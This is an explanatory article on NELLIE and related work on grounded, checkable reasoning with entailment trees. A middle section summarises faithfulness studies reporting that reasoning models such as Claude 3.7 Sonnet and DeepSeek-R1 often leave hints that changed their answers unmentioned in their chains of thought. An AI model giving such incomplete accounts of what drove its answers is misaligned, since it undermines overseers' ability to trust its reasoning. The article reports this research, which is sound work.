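# Benjamin Van Durme and Nathaniel Weir's work on explainable reasoning with entailment trees

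## Why build answers that can be checked step by step

An entailment tree is an explanation in ordinary sentences. The statement that needs support is at the top, the statements it follows from are below it, and items from a body of evidence, such as a collection of science facts, are at the bottom. Benjamin Van Durme, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, and Nathaniel Weir, who was Van Durme's doctoral student there from 2019 to 2024, have built question-answering systems that search for such trees and use the results to choose the answer. Weir's thesis was titled *Compositional Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning over Natural Language*. "Neuro-symbolic" means that neural networks generate and evaluate statements while an explicit procedure controls the search. Peter Clark of the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle, co-wrote several of the papers, and Kate Sanders led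 the one that applied the method to video. Weir, Clark and Van Durme set out the approach in *NELLIE* (2022), named after the system it describes.

### Entailment and entailment trees

A set of statements entails another statement if a reasonable reader who accepts the set would accept that statement too. For example, NELLIE produced a tree for the hypothesis that the kidneys filter wastes and byproducts. A hypothesis is the statement a system tries to support, usually a question and one answer option rewritten as a sentence. NELLIE split this one into the premises that a kidney is used for filtering blood and that blood contains wastes and byproducts. A set of premises that should together entail a hypothesis is called a decomposition. NELLIE then treated each premise as a hypothesis and found a stored fact to support it. One fact is that kidneys remove bodily waste from the blood, and the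 other is that blood carries chemical waste and excess water to the kidneys. The tree counts as grounded because its branches end in stored facts.

Anyone who knows roughly what kidneys do would accept this step without hesitation, and entailment in this sense requires no more than that. The step is not logically valid, because "X filters Y" and "Y contains Z" do not guarantee that X filters out Z. A coffee filter, for example, lets most of the coffee through.

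### What expert systems had and language models lack

Weir and colleagues present their work as a return to the expert system, a style of program from the 1970s and 1980s. A knowledge engineer sat down with a specialist and wrote out facts and if-then rules in a formal notation. Given a query, the program looked for a rule whose conclusion matched it, then tried to establish the rule's conditions in the same way, down to recorded facts. This is backward chaining. In the authors' example the query Contagious(flu) matches the rule

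Contagious(X) ⇐ OtherName(X, Y) ∧ Contagious(Y)

which reads: X is contagious if X is another name for Y and Y is contagious. With OtherName(flu, influenza) and Contagious(influenza) on file, the query succeeds, and the record of the search is a proof that anyone can inspect. The trouble is the labour. Somebody has to write every rule by hand, and a fact in a form that the rules do not anticipate might as well not exist.

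Language models don't need the rules to get from "influenza spreads from person to person" to "flu is contagious". But they usually explain their answers with a chain-of-thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer, which may not be based on any source and may contain made-up claims. Weir and Van Durme worry about this in medicine, law and hiring, where people want to trace a decision back to information they have reason to trust.

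Weir and Van Durme ask three things of a replacement. It should ground its inferences in a body of knowledge from an authoritative human source. Its explanations should have logical direction, meaning they show how the hypothesis follows from the facts rather than just collecting relevant facts. And it should answer questions roughly as accurately as its competitors in a domain that calls for many kinds of reasoning. By their account, earlier methods met at most two of these requirements. Chain-of-thought has no grounding. ExplanationLP assembled graphs of real facts without showing what followed from what. LAMBADA had grounding and direction, but only in simple domains where someone supplied the rules and one or two dozen facts. NELLIE works from thousands of facts and no handwritten rules. A language model proposes the decompositions, and trained classifiers called entailment filters reject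 those that do not hold.

### Three meanings of "faithful"

The authors call this algorithm "faithful-by-design". The word has several meanings, and the design earns it for one of them.

An explanation can be called faithful if it determined the answer. NELLIE's explanations meet this definition by construction, because the system can only answer by finding a tree. It searches for trees for every answer option, picks the option whose best tree scores highest, and gives no answer if it finds no tree.

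Faithful can also mean that the explanation agrees with its source, which depends entirely on the filters. A tree whose end points are all true facts may still support a falsehood because a step in between is bad. One tree in the paper supports the claim that sound can only travel through solids. It combines the facts that sound travels only through matter and that solids are made of matter, and the filters let the conclusion pass. Even among trees for correct answers, the researchers found fault with 11 of the 50 they read. But a tree gives the reader a definite place to look for a mistake, and the one about sound is in a single step, where a schoolchild could find it.

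An entailment tree does not explain the neural networks that helped build it. One network proposed the premises and others scored them, and how they reached their outputs is as obscure as it is for any language model. These scores can also determine the answer, because NELLIE can find trees for several options of the same question and then chooses between them by score, with each tree taking the score of its lowest-scoring step. A reader can compare the trees but cannot find out why that step scored, say, 0.93 in one and 0.91 in another.

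### Do models disclose what drove their answers?

The case for building answers that can be checked step by step is weaker if a language model's own written reasoning reliably explains its answers. Researchers usually test this by asking a model a multiple-choice question, asking it again with a hint that points to a particular option, and keeping the cases where the model switches to that option. The hint evidently changed the answer in those cases, so a full account of the reasoning should mention it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

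*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights. The 498 questions came from MMLU, a broad exam-style test, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The hints included claims that a Stanford professor favoured a certain wrong option, that the model itself had chosen it in an earlier conversation, or that it came from a stolen answer key. Such text hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4, used as a judge, found that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. The reasoning mentioned the stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, but the model's own supposed earlier answer only 35.5% of the time.

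I would not lean on the exact figures, and nor does Young.

A second method counted any matching phrase, such as "the professor said", as an acknowledgment and put only the remaining cases to a panel of three models. It gives an overall rate of 82.6%. For the professor hint, the first method gives 53.9% and the second gives 97.3%. The published rates also rank the models differently under the two methods, although Young writes that the ranking is stable. Qwen3.5-27B comes seventh by one method and first by the other, and OLMo-3.1-32B comes third and ninth. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly double Anthropic's figure, which Young suspects is due to more explicit hints, a changed model and a broader criterion. Even by the more lenient method, about one chain in six left out something that had changed the answer.

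Newer evidence is relevant to systems that answer from documents. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models identically worded cues about a user's preferences, such as a political leaning, either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. Among the answers that followed the preference, they counted how often the reasoning recorded a decision to follow it. This happened less often for all 15 models when the cue came from a tool. The gap ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points and was largest for OLMo-3.1-32B, which Young's main judge had ranked third.

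Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that omitting a hint does not make an explanation unfaithful. Any account of a network's computation in sentences must leave most of it out, they say, and the hint test wrongly counts incomplete accounts as false. They took chains that the test had flagged, from three small models, and replaced each with an ellipsis. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one, so the text had affected some of the answers. They also sampled repeatedly, and with 16 tries the chance that at least one chain mentioned the professor rose to nearly 90% for one model but stayed below 50% for the other two. For hints in metadata or formatting, more tries hardly raised the chance of a mention.

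The ellipsis result is the more useful of these, because a person reads one explanation, not the best of sixteen. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) pursued the same question by altering one step in a correct chain, cutting off the rest and making the model continue. With Gemma-2-9B, a small model, the altered step led to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time on grade-school arithmetic, 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning tasks. The kind of alteration differed between arithmetic and the other tasks, but the gap seems to come from difficulty, because numerical changes to harder arithmetic problems produced wrong answers 64.5% of the time. Written reasoning is therefore decent evidence of how a model reached its answer when the model needs that reasoning to get there. NELLIE was tested on school science questions, which are easy for current models, so if the pattern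 carries over, a chain-of-thought reveals least on those questions.

None of these experiments addresses the authors' complaint about sources. A chain could show exactly what led the model to its answer and still depend on a fact that the model recalled incorrectly.

### Translating the reasoning into logic

A theorem prover would not have made the mistake about sound and solids, but using one requires translating the text into formal logic. Weir and colleagues noted some successes with language models as translators, but judged reliable translation too hard for broad subject matter. For example, before a prover could use "a kidney is used for filtering blood" from the kidney tree, somebody would have to decide what "used for" implies and whether "filtering" blood is the same relation as "filtering" wastes.

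Three years later Weir, by then at Amazon Web Services, co-wrote *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025), which does use formal logic to check reasoning. It starts from a chain-of-thought that a model has already written. A language model translates each step into first-order logic, which expresses statements about objects and their properties using terms such as "all" and "some". Z3, an automatic solver, then compares the formula with everything established so far. If the earlier formulas entail the new one, the step passes; if they contradict it, VeriCoT reports a contradiction. Otherwise, the language model looks for a missing premise in the question, the documents or common sense, translates that too, and the solver tries again. VeriCoT labels a step ungrounded if it still lacks support, and untranslatable if the language model cannot put it into logic.

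The authors' example concerns Charlie, who was born in 2005, lives with a parent, and may or may not qualify for a benefit in 2023. The step "Charlie is at most 18 years old in 2023" becomes age(Charlie, 2023) ≤ 18. Nothing established so far yields this, so the model supplies a premise from common sense, that nobody's age exceeds the current year minus the year of birth:

∀x, y: age(x, y) ≤ y − birthYear(x)

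The solver can now derive the step. It then derives Qualifies(Charlie) from the source document's rule that a child under 21 who lives with a parent qualifies.

Even in this example, the formulas don't fully capture the intended meaning. If the chain had put Charlie at "at most 15", the step would be ungrounded, not contradicted by the new premise as Feng and colleagues write. The premise only limits his age to at most 18, which is compatible with at most 15. The conclusion also leaves out the year, so by these formulas Charlie still qualifies at 40.

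With Claude 3.5 Sonnet doing the translation, 45.2% of chains passed on ProofWriter, a set of puzzles built from explicit facts and rules, compared with 25.3% on biomedical questions and 15.2% on tax law. Chains that passed reached the right answer more often than chains overall: 94.1% against 75.8% on the puzzles, 87.0% against 80.0% on tax law, and 84.3% against 81.4% on biomedical questions. A pass is therefore informative, especially where the text already resembles logic. But most chains in the two professional domains do not pass, which fits the authors' earlier doubts about broad subject matter. A pass also does not establish that the chain determined the answer, since VeriCoT checks the text only after the model has written it.

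Feng and colleagues concede that the solver can verify the formulas but cannot guarantee that the original sentences or the added premises are correct. Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, call translation an "independent point of failure". A translator that writes "less than" for "greater than" can produce a formula that runs without error and gets the same verdict as the correct one. Of 950 machine translations in their main benchmark, 260 had this defect. They train another language model to compare the formula with the problem text. It scores a correct translation above a defective one about 96% of the time, but the proof then depends again on a neural model's judgment.

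Sadeddine and Suchanek designed VANESSA in 2025 to check chains-of-thought, and have since adapted it to answer questions directly in *Neuro-Symbolic Logical Reasoning with Textual Entailment*. They leave the deduction to a symbolic prover and use an entailment model only to match phrasings, such as "is a fan of bread" with "likes bread". They don't have a language model translate the whole problem into logic because they regard that as one more black box.

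## How NELLIE searches for a supported answer

NELLIE also has a symbolic prover at its centre, but this one treats each English sentence as a single symbol. It is written in Prolog, a programming language with backward chaining built in. Neural networks do everything that depends on the meaning of the sentences.

Weir and colleagues illustrate the process with the question of whether limestone, basalt, granite or marble is most useful for studying the history of living organisms. A language model rewrites each option as a hypothesis, for example that limestone is the most useful type, and the prover searches for trees for each one. The limestone tree combines the facts that limestone is a sedimentary rock, that sedimentary rocks contain fossils, and that fossils help people study the history of organisms. In this example, it scores 0.96 and a marble tree scores 0.43, so NELLIE answers limestone.

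When the researchers used GPT-J, a general language model, for the rewriting, accuracy fell by more than 10 points, partly because GPT-J tended to write true statements even for wrong options. A tree for such a statement could be entirely sound and still support the wrong answer.

### The three rules

The facts come from WorldTree, a hand-built collection of elementary science facts. The version NELLIE uses has about 9,000. The prover has three rules for connecting a hypothesis h to these facts. In the formulas, ⇐ means "if" and ∧ means "and".

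**Match a stored fact.** Retrieve a fact f, and accept h if f entails it.

PROVE(h) ⇐ RETRIEVE(h, f) ∧ ENTAILS(f, h)

**Generate two premises.** Have a language model write premises f₁ and f₂, check that together they entail h, then prove each of them.

PROVE(h) ⇐ RULEGEN(h, f₁, f₂) ∧ ENTAILS([f₁, f₂], h) ∧ PROVE(f₁) ∧ PROVE(f₂)

NELLIE can retrieve one premise, f₁, from the stored facts and have the model generate the other, f₂, to complete the step. Only f₂ still needs a proof.

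PROVE(h) ⇐ RETRIEVE(h, f₁) ∧ RULEGEN(h, f₁, f₂) ∧ ENTAILS([f₁, f₂], h) ∧ PROVE(f₂)

NELLIE first tries to match the hypothesis to a stored fact and decomposes it only if that fails. Two premises per step are enough, because a conclusion that needs three facts can follow from one fact and an intermediate statement that follows from the other two.

None of these rules is about science. For an expert system, people had to write the scientific rules themselves, such as the rule that a disease is contagious if it is contagious under another name. NELLIE instead uses each decomposition that passes the checks as a rule of this kind, made for one hypothesis.

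Some questions also describe a situation that no collection of facts could cover. One begins with the statement that cheetahs have come close to extinction and now have little genetic variation, and ends by asking what follows from this. NELLIE treats everything before the last sentence of a question as an extra fact, so it can combine the cheetahs' low variation with the stored fact that species with less genetic variation are less able to adapt.

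### Proposing premises that the facts can support

There are many reasonable ways to break up a hypothesis, but most lead to statements that WorldTree does not contain. A 3-billion-parameter version of Google's T5 language model writes the premises. Without guidance, it would not favor premises that match the stored facts, so NELLIE steers it in two ways.

One is to start from a fact, as in the third rule. NELLIE finds candidate facts by dense retrieval. A neural network turns every sentence into a list of numbers, and the researchers trained it to give a hypothesis numbers close to those of the facts that support it, even if the sentences share few words. NELLIE looks up the 15 nearest facts. The language model must then begin its output with one of them and add a second premise, so one of the step's two premises is grounded before the search continues.

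The other way uses the layout of WorldTree, whose facts are rows in 81 tables. Facts in the same table usually share a form, such as "___ is a kind of ___" or "___ causes ___". The researchers derived 150 templates from these forms, and the model can use one as a cue for its first premise. To choose templates for a hypothesis, NELLIE finds the training questions with the most similar wording and checks which tables contain the facts that support their answers.

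For each hypothesis it decomposes, NELLIE requests 40 pairs of premises without guidance, 40 with templates and 40 with retrieved facts. About 100 remain after it removes duplicates.

Many of these pairs are bad, and the entailment filters have to catch them. They read the two premises, the hypothesis and the question, and give a confidence that the step holds. A further "self-ask" filter is a language model trained to estimate whether a single statement is true. NELLIE discards a pair if any of these confidences is below 0.5. (The 0.43 for marble is presumably just for illustration, since a tree with such a weak step should not survive.)

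NELLIE is meant to rely on recorded facts, but its self-ask filter also uses the model's memory. The filter can only reject premises, and a premise that passes still needs a stored fact to support it. However, the filter can block a correct tree because one of its premises is true but surprising.

### A tree is as strong as its weakest step

A classical prover accepts a match, or "unification", only if filling in variables can make two expressions identical. English sentences almost never match in this way. *NLProlog* (Weber, Minervini and colleagues, 2019) therefore used weak unification, in which two expressions match to a degree between 0 and 1. It compared numerical representations of phrases, so "is located in" could match "lies in".

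NELLIE replaces this similarity with an entailment model's confidence that the stored fact entails the hypothesis. The advantage is that entailment, unlike a similarity score, has a direction. "Iron is a kind of metal" supports "iron is a kind of thing", but not the reverse.

A decomposed hypothesis gets the lowest of three numbers, namely the scores of its two premises and the confidence that they entail it:

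score(h) = min(score(f₁), score(f₂), confidence that f₁ and f₂ entail h)

One of the published trees supports the hypothesis that the particles in a block of iron move more rapidly as it melts. It has three decompositions and four matches with stored facts. The paper does not give confidences for these steps, so the ones below are invented.

| Step | Invented confidence |
|---|---|
| A block of iron is an object, and particles move faster when an object melts; so they do in the melting iron | 0.94 |
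| A block of something is an object, and iron is a thing; so a block of iron is an object | 0.92 |
| Stored fact: a block is a kind of object | 0.98 |
| Stored fact: iron is a kind of metal | 0.90 |
| Melting means becoming liquid by gaining heat energy, and added heat energy makes particles move faster; so melting does | 0.88 |
| Stored fact: melting turns solid matter into liquid by increasing heat energy | 0.97 |
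| Stored fact: molecules move faster as a substance's temperature increases | 0.81 |

The premise that the block is an object scores min(0.92, 0.98, 0.90) = 0.90. The premise about melting scores min(0.88, 0.97, 0.81) = 0.81. The whole tree scores min(0.94, 0.90, 0.81) = 0.81.

The last match has the lowest number because the stored fact is about rising temperature, while the premise it supports is about added heat energy. Adding heat usually raises the temperature, but while pure iron melts, the heat turns the solid into liquid and the temperature stays the same. The authors present this tree as an example of a high-quality proof, and most readers would probably accept it, though someone who remembers the physics can quickly find the weak point.

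Taking the minimum also reduces the work of searching. Suppose NELLIE has already found this tree and considers another way to decompose the top hypothesis, which the filters score at 0.78. The resulting tree cannot score above 0.78, however high its premises score, so NELLIE can drop the decomposition without trying to prove them. Weber and colleagues used the same shortcut and pointed out that it never discards the best proof, because adding steps can only lower a score or leave it unchanged.

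Without such shortcuts, the search would quickly grow too large to finish. A hundred pairs contain 200 premises. If each premise needed another hundred pairs, there would be 20,000 pairs at the second level and 4 million at the third. NELLIE also limits the search to a depth of five. It stops after 180 seconds per answer option, or once it has ten proofs of an option (two for a statement lower in the tree). A question with four options can therefore take up to 12 minutes.

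The guarantee about the best proof covers only the pruning. NELLIE samples its premises at random, so it may never generate the best decomposition, or it may run out of time first. The search also favours shallow trees. If both premises of a pair match stored facts directly, NELLIE accepts that result without searching deeper under the other pairs, even though one of them might have led to a higher score.

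### Entailer, the main competitor

The closest existing system was Entailer, which Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2022) built at the Allen Institute. It also works backwards from hypotheses and produces entailment trees, but the trees end in the model's own beliefs, which are statements the model answers yes to when asked whether they are true.

Entailer gives each statement a direct score, which is the model's confidence that it is true. It then decomposes the statement into premises and calculates a proof score by multiplying the premises' scores by the confidence that they entail the statement. If the proof score is higher than the direct score, Entailer keeps the decomposition; otherwise the statement becomes an end point. For example, decomposition helped with the statement that a suit of armour conducts electricity, because the model was unsure of it but confident that armour is made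 of metal and that metals conduct electricity.

The weakness of this design is that a false belief can support a tree. Entailer derived the conclusion that desert plants grow closer together from two premises, that deserts have little water and that plants crowd together to conserve water when it is scarce. The conclusion follows, but the second premise is false. NELLIE would have needed a stored fact to support that premise.

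Multiplying the confidences would also tend to give longer trees lower scores. The seven invented confidences for the iron tree multiply to about 0.53, whereas their minimum is 0.81. Because NELLIE uses the minimum, a tree with seven slightly doubtful steps can score as high as a tree with one, although the longer tree has more chances to be wrong.

### How accurate the answers were

Weir and colleagues first posted their results in 2022 and published them in 2024 at IJCAI, an AI conference. Later systems did better on the same questions.

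Both main tests use multiple-choice questions from school science exams. EntailmentBank comes with trees that experts wrote from WorldTree facts. Its original task was to reconstruct those trees, but the researchers went back to the exam questions to turn it into a question-answering test. The WorldTree questions come with lists of relevant facts, but a complete tree may not exist for every answer. The numbers below are percentages of correct answers.

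| System | EntailmentBank | WorldTree |
|---|---|---|
| NELLIE (3 billion parameters) | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Entailer-3B, up to three levels | 48.7 | 45.2 |
| Entailer-3B, one level | 64.9 | 47.7 |
| Entailer-11B, up to three levels | 73.2 | 73.2 |
| Entailer-11B, one level | 71.1 | 74.1 |

The authors emphasise NELLIE's margin of about 22 points over the multi-step Entailer of the same size. On EntailmentBank, the margin is partly because the small Entailer does badly with deeper trees, and the gap is 6.5 points when Entailer is limited to one level. On WorldTree, NELLIE leads by more than 23 points in both settings.

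The comparison is slightly uneven. Tafjord and colleagues built Entailer with 11 billion parameters and meant it to work on new datasets without further tuning. Weir and colleagues trained the smaller version themselves, in consultation with Entailer's designers, and tuned NELLIE's settings on EntailmentBank development questions. But NELLIE had the harder task, because it may need to consider hundreds or thousands of decompositions to find one that ends entirely in stored facts, while Entailer considers at most a couple of dozen. NELLIE's stronger result is that it came within three points of a much larger model under this restriction.

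Diff-Explainer scored 71.5% on WorldTree, the best result among systems that used real facts but did not show how the answer follows from them. NELLIE does show this, and it was almost as accurate. On EntailmentBank, it answered 76.4% of the easier questions correctly, but only 60.4% of those in the "challenge" category.

The researchers also removed each form of guidance to measure its contribution. Accuracy fell by 3 to 4 points without retrieved facts and by 1 to 1.5 points without templates. The smaller loss without templates is encouraging for using the method elsewhere, since few collections of text are organised in tables like WorldTree, but retrieval works with ordinary sentences.

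### Adding facts without retraining

An expert system should improve when somebody gives it new facts. To test whether NELLIE does, the researchers used OpenBookQA, a set of science questions that need both a fact from WorldTree and common knowledge. The armour question is typical because WorldTree includes the fact that metals conduct electricity, but not that a suit of armour is made of metal.

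Adding the common-knowledge facts to WorldTree raised NELLIE's accuracy on the questions by 11 to 12 points, and the share of correct statements for which it found a proof by 9 to 12 points, without retraining the neural networks. NELLIE did not use templates, because the new facts had no fixed form. In this test, guidance from retrieved facts raised accuracy by 5 points and the share of correct statements proved by 13 points.

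The added collection was unusually helpful because it contained one relevant fact for each question. The test therefore shows that NELLIE can find and use a missing fact once it is added, which is what a hospital or law firm would want after correcting its records. It doesn't show how much accuracy would improve with a large, untidy source of mostly irrelevant text.

### Where the search fails

The researchers sorted 136 wrong answers on EntailmentBank questions by cause. The most common cause was that NELLIE found no tree for the correct option. If it finds none for the other options either, it gives no answer. The test counts this as wrong, though a user might prefer it to a bad answer. But if the only tree it finds is a bad one for a wrong option, it chooses that option.

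Some of these failures come from the design of the search. Weir, Sanders and colleagues (2024) introduced a successor called TreeWise in *Enhancing Systematic Decompositional Natural Language Inference Using Informal Logic*. They note that NELLIE often wastes time on paraphrases of statements it has already considered. NELLIE also shows the premise-writing model at most one retrieved fact at a time, so the model cannot base a step on two facts that belong together.

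The filters create another trade-off. If the confidence required for entailment was too low, bad trees got through, and if it was too high, NELLIE found no trees. This was one of the two settings that mattered most when the researchers tuned NELLIE.

A common fault in the bad trees is that a member of a class wrongly inherits a property of the class. The authors' simple example is that penguins are birds and birds can fly, so penguins can fly. Entailer made the same kind of mistake when, from the premises that seeds are often found inside fruits and a strawberry is a fruit, it concluded that seeds are often found inside a strawberry. Both general statements are acceptable in normal use but have exceptions.

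Weir and colleagues also call this error the "fallacy of the undistributed middle", but that is a different mistake. Their tree about sound travelling only through solids is an example of that fallacy, since solids are not the only kind of matter. That argument would fail even if its premises had no exceptions. The difference matters for improving the filters, because a classifier could learn to reject the argument about sound from its form alone but would need information about penguins to reject the penguin argument.

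In other trees, the meaning of a word or phrase changes between steps. One tree supports the claim that cutting wood with a saw requires light, using the premise that "a saw requires light". NELLIE matched this premise with the stored fact that seeing requires light, confusing the tool with the past tense of "see". Another tree starts from the fact that something cools as heat is transferred from it, and concludes that temperature decreases when heat is applied. This wrongly applies a fact about the object losing heat to the object receiving it.

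### How far a reader can trust a tree

The researchers read 50 trees for correct answers and found 39 (78%) fully acceptable. With such a small sample, the true rate could plausibly be between about 65% and 87%.

For comparison, Tafjord and colleagues asked other people at their institute to judge 100 of Entailer's one-step explanations for correct answers, and the judges said the conclusion clearly followed in just over 70% of cases. The two figures are not directly comparable, because NELLIE's trees could have several steps and its own developers judged them, but both suggest that readers still need to check the explanations.

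The 78% also applies only to correct answers, and a user doesn't know in advance which answers are correct. If the sample is representative of the EntailmentBank questions, NELLIE gives a correct answer with a fully acceptable tree for about 56% of them (0.714 × 0.78). If a tree's stored facts are true but its hypothesis is false, it must contain a bad step, so a careful reader could in principle reject every such tree.

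Most of the 11 unacceptable trees had one incomplete decomposition, whose premises left out something the conclusion needed. These gaps may be hard to notice, because readers who know the subject can easily fill them in without realising it, and other readers may not know that anything is missing.

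## How to tell whether a reasoning step is valid

People who fill in gaps without noticing also cause problems in the training data for entailment filters, because people label the examples. Annotators usually see some premises and a conclusion, and answer yes or no to whether the conclusion follows. Tafjord and colleagues collected labels for about 3,700 of Entailer's decompositions this way. Their brief instructions left annotators to decide how big a gap to accept.

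Clark and colleagues at the Allen Institute wrote a prompt in 2023 to get the same judgment from a language model. In one of its examples, the premises are that an animal needs to breathe in order to live and that living things need water to live, and the conclusion is that animals need water to live. They marked the answer as yes, but the argument needs the premise that animals are living things, and the premise about breathing hardly helps. An annotator who supplies the missing premise without thinking will answer yes, while a stricter one will answer no, and the question doesn't specify which answer is right. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, mention that specialists also differ, with two research groups disagreeing on whether an explanation must state that a part of something is present in that thing.

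A system that uses a filter trained on such labels can reach correct answers through bad reasoning. In one case, a language model had to support the hypothesis that gravity keeps the Moon from changing its orbit. It offered the premises that gravity causes objects to orbit, that a person weighs less on the Moon, and that objects in orbit do not change their orbit. The answer is correct, but the second premise is irrelevant and the third is not always true. Counting correct answers would not reveal these flaws. The problem is also common in free-form reasoning. Lee and Hockenmaier cite a test in which the rate of invalid reasoning behind correct answers reached 51.8% on olympiad-level mathematics.

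*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), a guide for researchers, recommends mechanical checks where possible, such as verifying the arithmetic or running a proof checker. Steps written in everyday language can rarely be checked this way, so somebody has to judge them, and the judges need a shared standard.

### Relevance, acceptability and sufficiency

Weir and colleagues took their standard from informal logic, the study of arguments in ordinary language. In *Logical Self-Defense* (1977), Ralph Johnson and J. Anthony Blair proposed that the premises of a good argument are relevant, acceptable and sufficient.

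A premise is relevant if its truth makes a difference to the truth of the conclusion. Relevance comes in degrees. Whether birds can fly depends partly on the Earth having oxygen, since birds breathe, but more on birds having wings. A system like NELLIE would waste time proving an irrelevant premise.

A premise is acceptable if it is true, or at least if the arguer and the audience both accept it in the context. This criterion is awkward to apply in a tree search, because the system usually approves a step before looking for support for its premises.

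The premises are sufficient if together they supply all the grounds that make it reasonable to believe the conclusion. In *Relevance, Acceptability, and Sufficiency Today*, Blair (2012) called sufficiency a placeholder for whatever standard suits the situation, and argued that after thirty years of criticism the three criteria still had a place "in much-modified roles". Informal logic therefore provides criteria for judging a step but no fixed threshold for meeting them. Weir and colleagues set their threshold for a careful, reasonably well-informed reader with no training in semantics.

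They also added a test for redundancy, because proving the same thing twice wastes time. A premise is irrelevant if it doesn't support the hypothesis even on its own, and redundant if removing it makes no difference when the other premises are present. Suppose the hypothesis is that the Earth and the Moon are two objects, and the premises are that the Earth is an object, that planets are objects, and that the Moon is an object. The premise about planets is redundant because it adds nothing to the premise that the Earth is an object.

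Annotators score every premise from 1 to 5 for factuality (their version of acceptability), relevance and redundancy. Higher is better on all three, so a 5 for redundancy means the premise adds something new. They then score the whole step for sufficiency, using more than 30 conditions. A step whose only flaw is one false premise gets a 3. A step with any logical error gets at most a 2. If the premises leave out something a ten-year-old would supply, the step can still get a 4, but a larger gap limits it to 3. A step passes with a 4 or a 5, so the one about the Earth and the Moon, which scores 4, passes despite its redundant premise.

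These conditions distinguish two of the faults in NELLIE's trees, which would both get a "no" in a yes/no judgement. The argument about sound and solids contains a logical error, so it could score at most 2. The penguin argument could score 3 because its only fault is a false premise. Annotators may treat a generalisation such as "birds can fly" as true if its exceptions don't matter to the question, but this question is about penguins, which are an exception.

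### A worked example: the Grand Canyon

One question is which process best explains how the Grand Canyon became so wide: folding, erosion, deposition or sedimentation. The hypothesis is that erosion best explains it. A language model generated three premises, which the annotators scored as follows.

| Premise | Factuality | Relevance | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes in the Grand Canyon's landscape include becoming wider | 5 | 5 | 5 |
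| Erosion is one of the processes that can change a landscape | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| The Grand Canyon is a landscape | 5 | 3 | 5 |

The step as a whole got a 2 for sufficiency. All the premises are true and the conclusion is the right answer, but no premise connects erosion to the widening. Replacing "erosion" with "folding" shows the problem. Folding can also change a landscape, so the premises remain true, but they support a wrong answer just as well.

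In their explanation, the annotators call the third premise redundant, but that premise has a perfect score for redundancy and lost its marks for relevance. This does not affect the verdict, because a separate condition limits a step's score to 2 if the step assumes an effect without linking it to the cause.

### About a thousand scored steps

The resulting dataset, RDTE (Recognizing Decompositional Textual Entailment), has 267 decompositions from school science questions and 775 from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from different Wikipedia articles. GPT-4 and ChatGPT wrote the decompositions. Some support correct answers or statements further down a tree, and others support the wrong answer that GPT-4 selected as closest to correct.

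Four of the paper's authors did the scoring, with two of them on each item. Their raw agreement was .79, compared with .70 for the labels on Entailer's decompositions, the best earlier set. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when annotators always agree, was .53, compared with .34. The rubric may not account for all of the improvement, because the RDTE annotators had written the conditions and practised together, and they scored different material. An alpha of .53 also means that considerable disagreement remained. The authors discussed every item that one annotator passed and the other failed, and attributed most of these disagreements to a condition or flaw that somebody had missed.

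Only 27% of the decompositions passed. Almost half had an irrelevant premise, and 36% had a redundant one. These were raw proposals from 2023 models, so the figures describe the input to a filter, not the steps in finished trees.

No decomposition of a wrong science answer passed, but some decompositions of wrong HotpotQA answers did, because the annotators did not assess factuality there. They reasoned that a lay reader cannot be expected to know facts such as an actor's year of birth. A HotpotQA step can therefore pass with false premises, and the search for evidence has to detect them.

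### Why a cautious filter is better

Two numbers describe a filter. Precision (P) is the share of the steps it accepts that are valid, and recall (R) is the share of valid steps that it accepts. Weir and colleagues combine them in a measure called F0.5, which gives more weight to precision:

F0.5 = 1.25 × P × R / (0.25 × P + R)

They compared filters on RDTE by this measure, using the annotators' labels as the standard. All numbers are percentages.

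| Filter | Science: P / R | F0.5 | HotpotQA: P / R | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NELLIE's RoBERTa filter | 33 / 76 | 37 | 32 / 95 | 36 |
| Entailer-11B | 45 / 68 | 48 | 33 / 90 | 38 |
| GPT-4, earlier yes-or-no prompt | 40 / 72 | 44 | 43 / 95 | 48 |
| GPT-4, RDTE rubric and examples | 55 / 90 | 59 | 49 / 74 | 53 |
| RoBERTa trained on GPT-4's labels | 68 / 57 | 66 | 56 / 56 | 56 |

RoBERTa is a small language model that NELLIE already used as one of its filters. The last row shows the same kind of model with new training, and it scores highest in both domains. On science questions, however, it misses far more valid steps than GPT-4 does, and GPT-4 would score higher, about 68 to 62, if precision and recall were weighted equally.

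A cautious filter helps because accepting an invalid step does more harm than rejecting a valid one. Each invalid step makes the search try to prove premises that cannot help, and the step may end up in a tree. If the filter rejects a valid step, the model has usually proposed other ways to reach the same hypothesis. Suppose 27 of 100 candidate steps are valid. Given their precision and recall for science, GPT-4 would accept about 24 valid steps and 20 invalid ones, while the new RoBERTa would accept about 15 valid and 7 invalid. But caution also makes deep trees harder to find. If the filter accepts each valid step with a probability of 57% and its mistakes are independent, it accepts all three decompositions in a given valid tree only about 19% of the time.

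Two of every three steps that NELLIE's old filter accepted here were invalid, partly because the filter had learned from more lenient labels and was now being tested on unfamiliar material. The RDTE rubric is much stricter. On an earlier dataset, GPT-4 with this rubric rejected more than half of the steps labelled valid, even though the comparison included only steps whose yes-or-no labels the annotators had agreed on.

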